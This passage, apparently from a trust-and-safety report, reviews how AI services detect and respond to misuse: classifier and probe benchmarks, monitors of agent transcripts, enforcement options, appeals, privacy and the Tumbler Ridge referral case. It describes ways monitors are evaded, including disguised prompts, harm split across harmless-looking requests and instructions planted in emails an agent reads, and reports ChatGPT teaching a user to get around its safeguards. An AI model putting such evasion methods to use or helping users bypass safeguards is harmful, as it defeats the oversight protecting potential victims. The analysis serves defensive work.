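| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

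The clearest result is that the final design costs about a thirtieth as much as the first generation. Anthropic says it adds around 1% to the model's running cost, which makes it realistic to monitor every exchange continuously.

The new refusal rate is 0.05%, down from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues' table gives for the first-generation design. This is a smaller improvement than their comparison with the 0.38% rate from 2025 suggests, and the two middle designs refused less often than the final one. These rates count every refusal, including any correct ones, so they aren't quite false-positive rates.

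Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. They would have found three or four at the first generation's rate. The lower rate is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show that the final design is more robust than the two middle ones. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody found one for the design with two classifiers during its bug bounty either, but expert testers working outside the bounty later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

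### Specialised detectors and general models

Most companies can't build such a system and have to buy or download a detector. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised detectors with general language models. They collected 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts in 11 categories, from fraud to weapons, and produced more than 5,000 disguised versions. The general models received only a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

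| System | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (specialised, runs on GPT-3.5) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

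(The original table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. The order above is the one that fits the separate results for each category.)

LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the disguised prompts but almost none of the plain ones, apparently because it had learned to recognize known tricks, which plainly worded harmful requests don't contain. Such a detector would miss the fraudulent bank message, as would CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection. In the fraud category, Prompt Guard flagged nothing, LLM Guard 3.3%, Lakera Guard 83.3% and GPT-4 96.7%. Each category seems to have contained only about 30 plain prompts, so small differences could be due to chance, but the difference between 3% and 97% is far too large for that.

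Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered prompts they had themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Adding a separate call that asks the same model whether a request is harmful could therefore be a cheap improvement for some products.

The study covers only single text prompts, not conversations or outputs. All its models are now old, and it could not include the monitors that large AI companies run internally. Its conclusion that general ability matters more than specialised training also needs qualifying, because the weak products had learned narrow patterns. A study from November 2026 shows that a specialised monitor given plenty of examples of the actual harm can do much better.

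Alfano and colleagues, at the AI developer Reflection AI, trained a probe to recognise cyber misuse of the company's model, Beam. The probe condenses the activations for each token into 64 features and keeps a running memory of the conversation. To train it, the researchers divided long conversations into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. A language model then labelled each passage by answering a fixed series of policy questions. With over a million labelled passages, the probe could learn whether a conversation contained harm and where it occurred.

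The researchers set each monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, then tested it on 6,282 new conversations. The probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large general model given a written policy, flagged 72.7%.

Despite that 20-point lead, the probe also wrongly flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. The two were almost level at identifying conversations that contained harm somewhere, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's advantage was in locating the harm, which matters most to a company that wants to interrupt the model at the right moment. A company that reviews whole conversations later would gain much less at this setting. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe was clearly better at identifying harmful conversations too (80.2% against 64.9%).

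The general models did better than the probe on some other material. Kimi K3 wrongly flagged one of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, while the probe flagged about 18. The general models were also more accurate on isolated cybersecurity questions when false positives had to stay low. Kimi K3 judged each passage only once, whereas the probe was trained on labels that each took many judgements. A slower general monitor might narrow the gap.

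### Flags that come too early or too late

An AI agent can act on a harmful request within seconds, and a later flag can't undo some actions, such as emailing stolen passwords to a criminal. Pramod and colleagues released a benchmark in October 2026 to test whether monitors flag harm in time. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through requests that each look harmless. In others, the user is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from material the agent reads, such as an email. In the rest, the conversation is harmless or the agent refuses.

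For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts an email designed to steal employees' passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 counts as in time, one before message 25 as early, and one after message 68 as late.

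They tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 language models with different instructions and three systems based on ready-made safety classifiers. The table gives results for four configurations running on the open model Gemma 4, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Spread-out harm: caught | Spread-out harm: in time | Planted instructions: caught | Planted instructions: in time |
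|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; judges what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | – |
| Whole conversation; judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations from the conversation, picked out by a first model | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Harm spread over many harmless-looking requests is harder to catch. The monitor that checked one message at a time missed more than a fifth of these cases, while those that also considered the earlier conversation missed about one in twenty. But the second monitor, which used this context to assess the combined effect of the tasks, was little better than chance at detecting agents that followed planted instructions. Instructing it to assess the agent's actions largely solved this problem and hardly affected its results on spread-out harm.

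The monitors were much worse at timing than at detection. Even the best one flagged only half of the spread-out cases within the window, and most of the mistimed flags were early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, many fell on preparatory steps, and only one came before any harmful content had appeared.

The downside of an early flag depends on what the flag triggers. Stopping the agent interrupts someone who may have done nothing wrong yet, but if the flag only queues the conversation for closer attention, flagging early could be an advantage. A playbook can therefore set a low threshold for watching a conversation and a higher one for interrupting it.

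In some transcripts, the agent refused the first harmful request. Most of the models tested still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts when judging the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as errors because the agent did no harm. A fraud team might disagree, because a user who keeps making harmful requests is worth knowing about even if the agent refuses every one.

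Alfano and colleagues also measured when their probe first raised an alert in 2,828 conversations with harmful content. The first alert came during the first harmful passage in 56% of conversations, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alert. These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's, because an alert after the first harmful passage may still come before the user has achieved anything, in which case it would count as in time under the harm-window rule.

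Each of these tests is limited to a single prompt or conversation, so none covers harm spread over many accounts. In the network of fake dating apps, for example, no single exchange showed the fraud.

### Why test scores overstate performance in use

The false-positive rates in these tests would be unworkable in many live services. At the benchmark's limit of 10%, a service with 10 million conversations a day would flag a million harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues measured their 5% setting on harmless conversations chosen to be difficult, and the probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. At that lower rate, the same service would still flag 56,000 conversations a day. A stricter 1% setting would reduce that number, but it also lowered the probe's recall for harmful passages from 93.1% to 65%.

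Real traffic is also harder to screen than material written for a test. Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on conversations from their own automated attacks and on data from deployment, and reported the results for each.

| Source of conversations | Setting | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | 5% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 5% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
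| Automated attacks | 1% | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Deployment | 1% | 72.7% | 1.3% |

The probe both missed more harm and raised more false alarms on deployment data, even though its training had included such data. A monitor trained only on invented conversations would probably lose more accuracy.

The labels in these tests may also make the monitors look better than they are. Alfano and colleagues left a passage out of the scoring when the labelling model could not reach a clear answer about it. That is sensible for training, but it removes the borderline cases that cause the most trouble in practice. In the benchmark from Pramod and colleagues, one model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the results of their actions, and other models marked where the harm began. On 40 transcripts marked twice by different models, the two agreed on the exact message where it began only 67.5% of the time.

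Some errors can make a probe seem less accurate than it is. When Alfano and colleagues read passages from harmful conversations that the probe had supposedly flagged by mistake, many appeared to be harmful.

Choosing a monitor's threshold on the test data gives it another advantage, because a company has to set the threshold before it sees the traffic. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on separate data, the share of spread-out cases that Gemma 4 flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

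Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score on their benchmark is not evidence of resistance to someone deliberately trying to evade the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and their probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had never faced the probe, so it could not adapt. Anthropic's human testing is stronger evidence of resistance to deliberate evasion, because participants knew how the system worked and learned which of their attempts had succeeded.

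A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. During Anthropic's first test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. A company should therefore test the whole product, including whether a flag stops the output.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on using language models to detect or investigate fraud. None gave a clear figure for the delay or dollar cost of each decision, or showed whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Gabani worked alone and searched less specifically for cost figures on fraud than for material on moderation, so the review may have missed some. Still, a company concerned mainly with fraudulent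 bank messages can't take these figures from the literature.

A company can measure precision, delay and cost by running a monitor silently on its own traffic and having people check a sample of the flags. Recall is much harder to measure. In the worked example, the first check leaves nearly 10 million conversations unflagged, and five of them are harmful. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would almost certainly find nothing and might conclude that the monitor had caught everything. A better way to measure recall is to add realistic test cases to the traffic, count how many the monitor catches, and write new ones whenever a complaint reveals a kind of misuse that the tests left out.

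## Reports from live services on review, intervention and enforcement

When a monitor flags a conversation, the company still has to decide whether the user did anything wrong and what to do about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they make these decisions, but they have published less about how well their procedures work.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in some detail. It is about violence, but the steps would suit most kinds of misuse.

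1. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists search content and behaviour for signs of a violation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case or gives it low priority, passes it on for closer review, or finds a violation.
4. If there are signs of serious harm outside the chat, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria. Only a small share of cases get this far.
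5. If the offence justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.
6. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision.

A fraud team would rely on the second step. A reviewer who sees a single text asking a customer to confirm a payment can't tell whether a bank employee or a thief requested it. If the same account has requested that text in the names of nine different banks, and then asked how to reassure a customer who suspects a scam, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the user is a thief.

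Immediate bans make sense for threats of violence, but the timing is harder to judge for organised fraud. Closing one account warns its owner, who may abandon the others before investigators find them. Waiting leaves more people exposed to the fraud. A reasonable compromise is to pause the account at once, spend a few hours looking for linked accounts, and then ban them all at the same time.

OpenAI's account omits how many flags reviewers dismiss and how long a case waits for review. A company should track both for its own service. Sidhu and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, and reviewers who dismiss nearly everything they see are likely to start skimming. A long wait makes the review less useful, since a fraudster can send thousands of messages overnight.

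Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a separate procedure for organised operations. Investigators get leads from partners, public sources and the company's own monitors. They try to work out who is behind the activity before banning the accounts, then use the findings to improve classifiers and policies. A small deployer rarely needs to identify who is behind an account, but it should copy the last step, because otherwise the same method will work for the next user.

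### Responses from mildest to strongest

Companies have several options between ignoring a request and banning the user.

| Response | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | Subjects with both harmless and harmful uses | Legitimate users lose detail |
| Refusal | Requests that are unacceptable whoever makes them | The user can reword the request or try another product |
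| Warning in the chat | People who might stop once they know they have crossed a line | A determined offender learns what the monitor notices |
| Ending the chat | Conversations that keep returning to a harmful subject | The user can start another chat |
| Transfer to a weaker model | Subjects where the strongest model adds most of the danger | Harmless users get worse answers |
| Identity or purpose check | Work that attackers and defenders both do | Users have to hand over personal information |
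| Temporary pause | Repeated violations, or a case awaiting review | An innocent user loses access for a time |
| Ban | Serious or persistent misuse | The user may return under another name |

A company that gives a partial answer doesn't have to guess what the user intends. OpenAI allows factual and historical questions about violence but withholds instructions someone could follow. In October 2026 it announced tighter limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. People can still ask how an attack affected a community or what the warning signs were. The limits apply to every user, so a historian with a good reason for asking gets the same reduced answer as everyone else. Teenagers also lose practical information about weapons and security systems, even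 when their question looks harmless.

Warnings give the user a chance to stop. If someone asks ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, OpenAI may warn them, suspend the account temporarily or, after repeated violations, remove it permanently, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes interventions that interrupt the behaviour and point people towards help. This approach suits someone worried about their own conduct, but a professional fraudster already knows the rules and would mostly learn from a warning to change their wording.

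Transferring a request to a weaker model is a newer option. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests, including many about hacking and biology, to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. The user still got an answer, but without the stronger model's extra ability. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that it had set the safeguards cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

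That average hides large differences between users. Someone planning a holiday might never notice the safeguards, but Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research because so many biology questions would go to a weaker model. Anthropic also acknowledged that a classifier it added when redeploying Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A company that uses transfers should therefore measure them separately for each profession or type of task.

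Anthropic also had to reverse its decision not to tell users about a restriction. At launch, it covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, and researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within days, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer, 2026).

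For most products, it is better to tell users when the service transfers them to a weaker model, even though some attackers will learn which wording triggered the transfer. A user who doesn't know about it may rely on a poor answer, or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work.

Identity checks let a company keep a capability available to people it has reason to trust. Anthropic began introducing them for a few uses in April 2026 to prevent abuse and enforce its rules, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The company also gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. That access depends on the customer's occupation as well as their identity. An identity document alone wouldn't show whether someone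 asking about a software flaw intends to repair or exploit it.

OpenAI's software estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a user is under 18. An adult whom it wrongly treats as a teenager can confirm their age through an identity check by an outside company, Persona. The adult has to hand over personal information to do this, so errors in the estimate affect privacy as well as convenience.

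Pausing an account is a step between a warning and a ban. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). By October it was working on similar alerts for pauses. Parents learn that there is a problem but can't read the conversations.

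A playbook shouldn't require staff to try each response in turn. They needn't warn someone who is building working ransomware before taking stronger action. For the writing assistant, one ambiguous bank message might justify no action, while a sudden run of 300 would justify pausing the account until someone has reviewed it. The entry for each scenario should state how much evidence each response requires and who can approve it.

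### Measuring the effect of warnings and pauses

In December 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent violent extremism, on in-chat warnings and temporary pauses. The aim is to intervene earlier, before violence-related harm occurs.

A warning may make some people reconsider, but counting the users who stopped would exaggerate its effect. Suppose a company warns 1,000 users and 700 of them never trigger the monitor again. Some of the 700 were only curious and would have stopped anyway. Others learned to avoid the monitor or moved to another product. If 640 out of 1,000 similar users who received no warning also stopped triggering it, the warning accounts for about 60 of the 700.

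The most reliable way to test warnings is to assign them at random, but that would be hard to defend when someone may be about to hurt another person. For less urgent misuse, a company could compare two wordings, or compare warning users after the first violation with warning them after the second. It could also introduce warnings in one country before another and compare the results, although other differences between the countries might affect them. In each case, the company should count complaints from victims as well as flags, because a user who has learned to evade the monitor produces fewer flags but may do just as much harm.

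An account can't break any rules while it is locked, so a fall in violations during a pause doesn't show that the pause changed the user's behavior. To test whether pauses work, the company should measure violations in the weeks after access returns and check whether the user opened a second account during the pause.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and overturned the ban in about 1,700 of them (3.3%).

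The 1.45 million banned accounts include some banned for violating Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on supported countries. One person can also hold many accounts, so the total doesn't measure how many people misused Claude for harm. The figures omit how many users Anthropic warned or suspended, so they can't show whether these milder measures made some bans unnecessary.

The low rate of successful appeals is weak evidence that Anthropic bans the right people, because many wrongly banned users may not appeal. If one in ten does, and Anthropic corrects every mistaken ban that a user appeals, the 1,700 successful appeals imply 17,000 mistaken bans, about 1.2% of the total. If only one in a hundred does, they imply 170,000, or nearly 12%. Nobody outside the company can tell which appeal rate is closer to the truth, and the company may not know either.

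Earlier figures suggest that many banned users never consider appealing. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans and 36,000 appeals for the second half of 2024, and 690,000 bans and about 35,000 appeals for the following six months. Bans likely fell while appeals barely changed because the number of bans depends heavily on accounts that people create in bulk and abandon once they lose access. If so, the share of genuine customers who appeal could be much higher than the overall figures suggest.

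A company can check its decisions without relying on appeals by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of bans without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. The sample should also include dismissed cases, because appeals reveal only the mistakes that hurt users, and a fraudster has no reason to appeal when a case is wrongly dismissed.

Deployers need their own appeals process. A user of the writing assistant has no relationship with the model's provider, so the deployer has to hear the complaint and, if necessary, raise it with the provider. OpenAI cannot unblock an individual identifier, which is one reason to settle doubtful cases before the provider intervenes.

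### Reports from users and victims

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people, rather than automated monitoring, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. This suggests that monitoring was less reliable for the AI services, which also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

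About half of these service failures involved poor performance, 36% were failed deployments, and the rest were invalid outputs. Customers notice when a service is slow and have reason to complain, but in misuse the user is often the offender, and the victim may never have used the product. The study therefore can't show what share of misuse people would report. For fraud, that share could be much lower than 38%.

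It does show why a company needs a plan for handling reports. Staff often had to reassign the AI incidents to a different team, partly because people had reported them, and the incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than those in other services. Whoever receives the first complaint about an AI product should be able to tell a broken feature from a fraud and know where to send each.

The reporting form should be open to people without an account, but the pensioner who lost her savings probably doesn't know which product wrote the message. Her bank may see the same wording in several cases and contact the likely companies. The writing assistant's staff would then need to search their logs for the text before the logs expire, ideally with a tool that returns only close matches so that they don't have to read unrelated conversations.

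Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found reporting channels in six. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with user reports. OpenAI's guidance for developers covers ways for users to report child sexual abuse material, according to EconoTimes.

### How much companies disclose

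The same review found that about half of the 11 developers described a dedicated process for investigating and responding to incidents. Others mentioned one without explaining how it worked, as OpenAI's framework did with its incident response plan. Eight developers clearly offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting technical flaws. These were more common than general reporting channels.

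Sidhu and colleagues caution that they studied public documents, not internal practice. The two can differ greatly. For example, they found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet Anthropic bans hundreds of thousands of accounts every six months. Outsiders who read only a company's main safety document could easily underestimate what the company does. They could also overestimate it if the company rarely follows a process it describes.

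*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. Several concern misuse, including whether a company discloses how and how often it enforces its usage policy, and whether it discloses if misuse incidents have occurred. Another covers whether the company gives users a way to send feedback and publishes a summary of that feedback.

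The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. But several companies that were in both editions also scored lower, including OpenAI, which fell by 14 points, and Meta, which fell by 29.

Companies disclosed less about how people use their models than about most other areas. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of accounts Anthropic's 1.45 million bans represent. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027. The report would be most informative if it gave the number of flags, the share that reviewers dismissed, the waiting times and the results of appeals, all for the same period.

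### Logging and privacy

Someone who reviews a conversation in context has to read private messages, which may include details about a user's health, marriage or employer. Investigators may also need a record of an AI agent's actions and permission changes, because the conversation alone may not show what the agent did.

OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep this material for about 30 days, and Anthropic keeps flagged content much longer. Outside requests can extend those periods. Anthropic says a US government agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but that disclosing the data requires a separate legal or emergency request. The logs that companies keep to catch fraudsters therefore also contain private conversations that authorities may request and thieves may want to steal.

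OpenAI gives trained reviewers limited access to user information on secure systems, under confidentiality rules. It doesn't say how many people have that access or how many conversations they read. A smaller company can adopt similar limits without much expense. A reviewer would open only the flagged conversation and as much of the account's history as the case requires. The system would log each access and the reason for it, and a manager would check a sample of the logs.

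Reviewers can also work with a code in place of the user's name. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies either obtain informed consent for monitoring or use rigorous methods such as pseudonyms and aggregation. Companies can't make consent to abuse monitoring optional, because fraudsters would opt out. Pseudonyms are more practical, as long as a separate employee can match the code to an account that needs suspending. They protect users only partly, because a person's messages may still identify them.

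When a provider stores none of a business customer's content, its reviewers cannot put a flag into context. A deployer that chooses this arrangement for privacy reasons needs its own trained reviewers and log. If it has neither, nobody can carry out the second step of the review.

Another way to limit how much staff read of users' conversations is to analyse the conversations in groups. Software can summarise each conversation, remove names and other identifying details, and group similar summaries. Staff then see a description of each group, such as "requests for payment reminders in the names of several banks", and the number of accounts involved. To protect individuals, the software can hide any group below a minimum size.

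Grouping conversations works well for finding a new scam that hundreds of accounts have started to use, but the minimum group size would hide a single dangerous person's conversations. Grouping can also fail to protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues note research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data. A company could use grouped analysis to discover patterns and reserve individual review for accounts that match a serious pattern.

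Critics of monitoring worry about its effect on people who have done nothing wrong. A novelist might avoid asking about poisons, and a woman planning to leave a violent husband might not describe his threats if she thinks a stranger could read them. People with intrusive violent thoughts might be especially reluctant to ask for help if they fear a company will misunderstand them. Monitoring can cause this harm even if it never flags anyone, because people change their behaviour when they learn of it.

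OpenAI replies that it balances privacy and civil liberties against safety, restricts what reviewers can see, and consults civil liberties experts. It also distinguishes between kinds of risk. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to professional help, and that OpenAI does not contact the police about them. This policy should reassure some of the people who most need to speak freely.

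Restrictions on reviewers reduce the harm from reading a conversation, but they don't show how many people avoid certain subjects because staff might read what they write. A company could get some idea by surveying users about the subjects they avoid, or by comparing how often people ask about sensitive subjects before and after it explains its monitoring more clearly. Neither method would reach people who had already stopped using the product. Publishing the number of conversations staff read each year would also help, because users could then judge how likely staff are to read theirs.

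## Cases of threatened violence and the decision to contact police

Banning a user who seems to be planning an attack removes one tool but does not stop the person from carrying it out. The company then has to consider a referral, which means reporting the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. People can die if the company fails to report a real threat, but a mistaken referral can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a story. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025, and what happened afterwards strongly influenced its current rules.

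### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Over several days that month, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the chats, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some of them believed the chats were a sign of real violence and wanted the company to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

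*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, quotes the company's policy at the time, which reserved police referrals for "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI concluded that the chats did not meet this threshold.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school in Tumbler Ridge. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that 27 people were injured. Van Rootselaar then died by suicide.

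Most of the process worked in June 2025. The monitor flagged the chats, people read them, and the company enforced its usage policy. A better classifier would not have helped at that point, because the flag was already correct and the outcome depended on how staff responded to it.

It is still unclear who made the decision. Fortune (2026) describes a group of staff who debated the question and decided against a referral, while The Decoder attributes the decision to management. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police. That allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). According to Gizmodo's summary of OpenAI's public description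 of its process, a human reviewer who found an imminent threat to others could report it, which leaves open whether the reviewer needed anyone's approval.

### What came out after the attack

People may now judge the June decision by facts that nobody at OpenAI had at the time. The reviewers had several days of violent scenarios and the account's history to consider, and they disagreed with one another. According to OpenAI, they saw no credible or imminent plan.

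After the attack, OpenAI found that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which its systems for catching banned users had missed. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* reports that police had previously seized firearms from her. If so, the police knew something that would have made the chats look much more serious, and that OpenAI probably couldn't have known.

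In September 2026, an American journalist published some of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that in them, ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. It isn't clear whether the reviewers read those exchanges in June 2025. If they did, the case for a referral was stronger than the company's description suggests, because someone who works at evading safeguards is more worrying than someone who writes a violent scene and moves on.

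Without the full record, outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI should have contacted police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, accused the company of withholding the chats from the province. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

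Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but police would have had nearly eight months to act on it. They might have connected the chats with the earlier seizure and checked what weapons were in the house, or they might have visited once, found no offence and closed the file.

The second account also shows that when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, it lost sight of someone some of its staff considered dangerous. Closing a case a few weeks after a ban is reasonable for fraud, but this case would have needed to stay open much longer.

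### What OpenAI changed

Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*). The letter followed a meeting in Ottawa that Canadian ministers called disappointing. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting people who return after a ban, lower its threshold for referrals and set up direct contacts with Canadian authorities, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes her as adding that OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it came across the account today.

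Under OpenAI's new threshold, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral to police (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with flagged cases and set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force.

OpenAI published its criteria for notifying the police in April 2026, a few days after Altman apologised to the town. The wording is almost the same as before: OpenAI says it notifies them of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But it now accepts evidence other than an explicit plan, since a user may be dangerous without spelling one out.

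The word "imminent" is still ambiguous. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, yet O'Leary says the account would now qualify, so in practice the word can't mean "within the next few days". A new reviewer who had only the published text could reasonably read it that way and repeat the decision of June 2025. Written examples of cases that do and don't qualify would help more than replacing "imminent" with another adjective.

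OpenAI now also notifies some parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent can then lock away a gun or find a counsellor that evening, without involving the police. But the notice reaches only families who have linked their accounts, and it could be dangerous if the teenager is threatening someone at home. Van Rootselaar's first victims were members of her own family. Before sending a notice, staff should check whether the chats mention the parents.

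The limits that OpenAI announced in October 2026 mostly affect what ChatGPT will discuss. It will withhold reconstructions of past attacks and avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm they caused, as Constantin reports. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with any information the user could misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company doesn't define those warning signs. These measures could make ChatGPT less useful to someone planning an attack, but they don't change how OpenAI decides whether to refer a user to police.

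### What the number of referrals leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. This is the only figure it has given. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company has not disclosed: the countries and agencies involved, the number of threats against specific people, any resulting arrests or charges, totals for earlier quarters, and the number of users or conversations behind the referrals.

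People outside OpenAI would need figures from an earlier quarter to tell whether the lower threshold led to more referrals, and data on outcomes to tell how many referrals involved people who posed no danger. It would also help to know how many cases OpenAI investigated and decided not to refer, because the Tumbler Ridge account would have been one of them.

OpenAI already publishes comparable numbers for the requests it receives from governments. According to its *Trust & transparency*, it received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. It made about seven times as many referrals in the following three months, so it now seems to contact the authorities in urgent cases far more often than they contact it. The safety report due in early 2027 would be a natural place to break down the referrals, but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't promised counts by country.

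OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots and links to two news stories as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, which Rijo traces to the BBC through a Kyrgyz news site, is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

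The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The objection matters whatever the outcome of the case. A message such as "yes, and then the police arrive" could be the next line of a story ChatGPT was helping to write, or a man's answer to a question about his plans. Only ChatGPT's previous reply would show which. The replies could also count against the user, for instance if ChatGPT urged him to get help and he kept asking about weapons.

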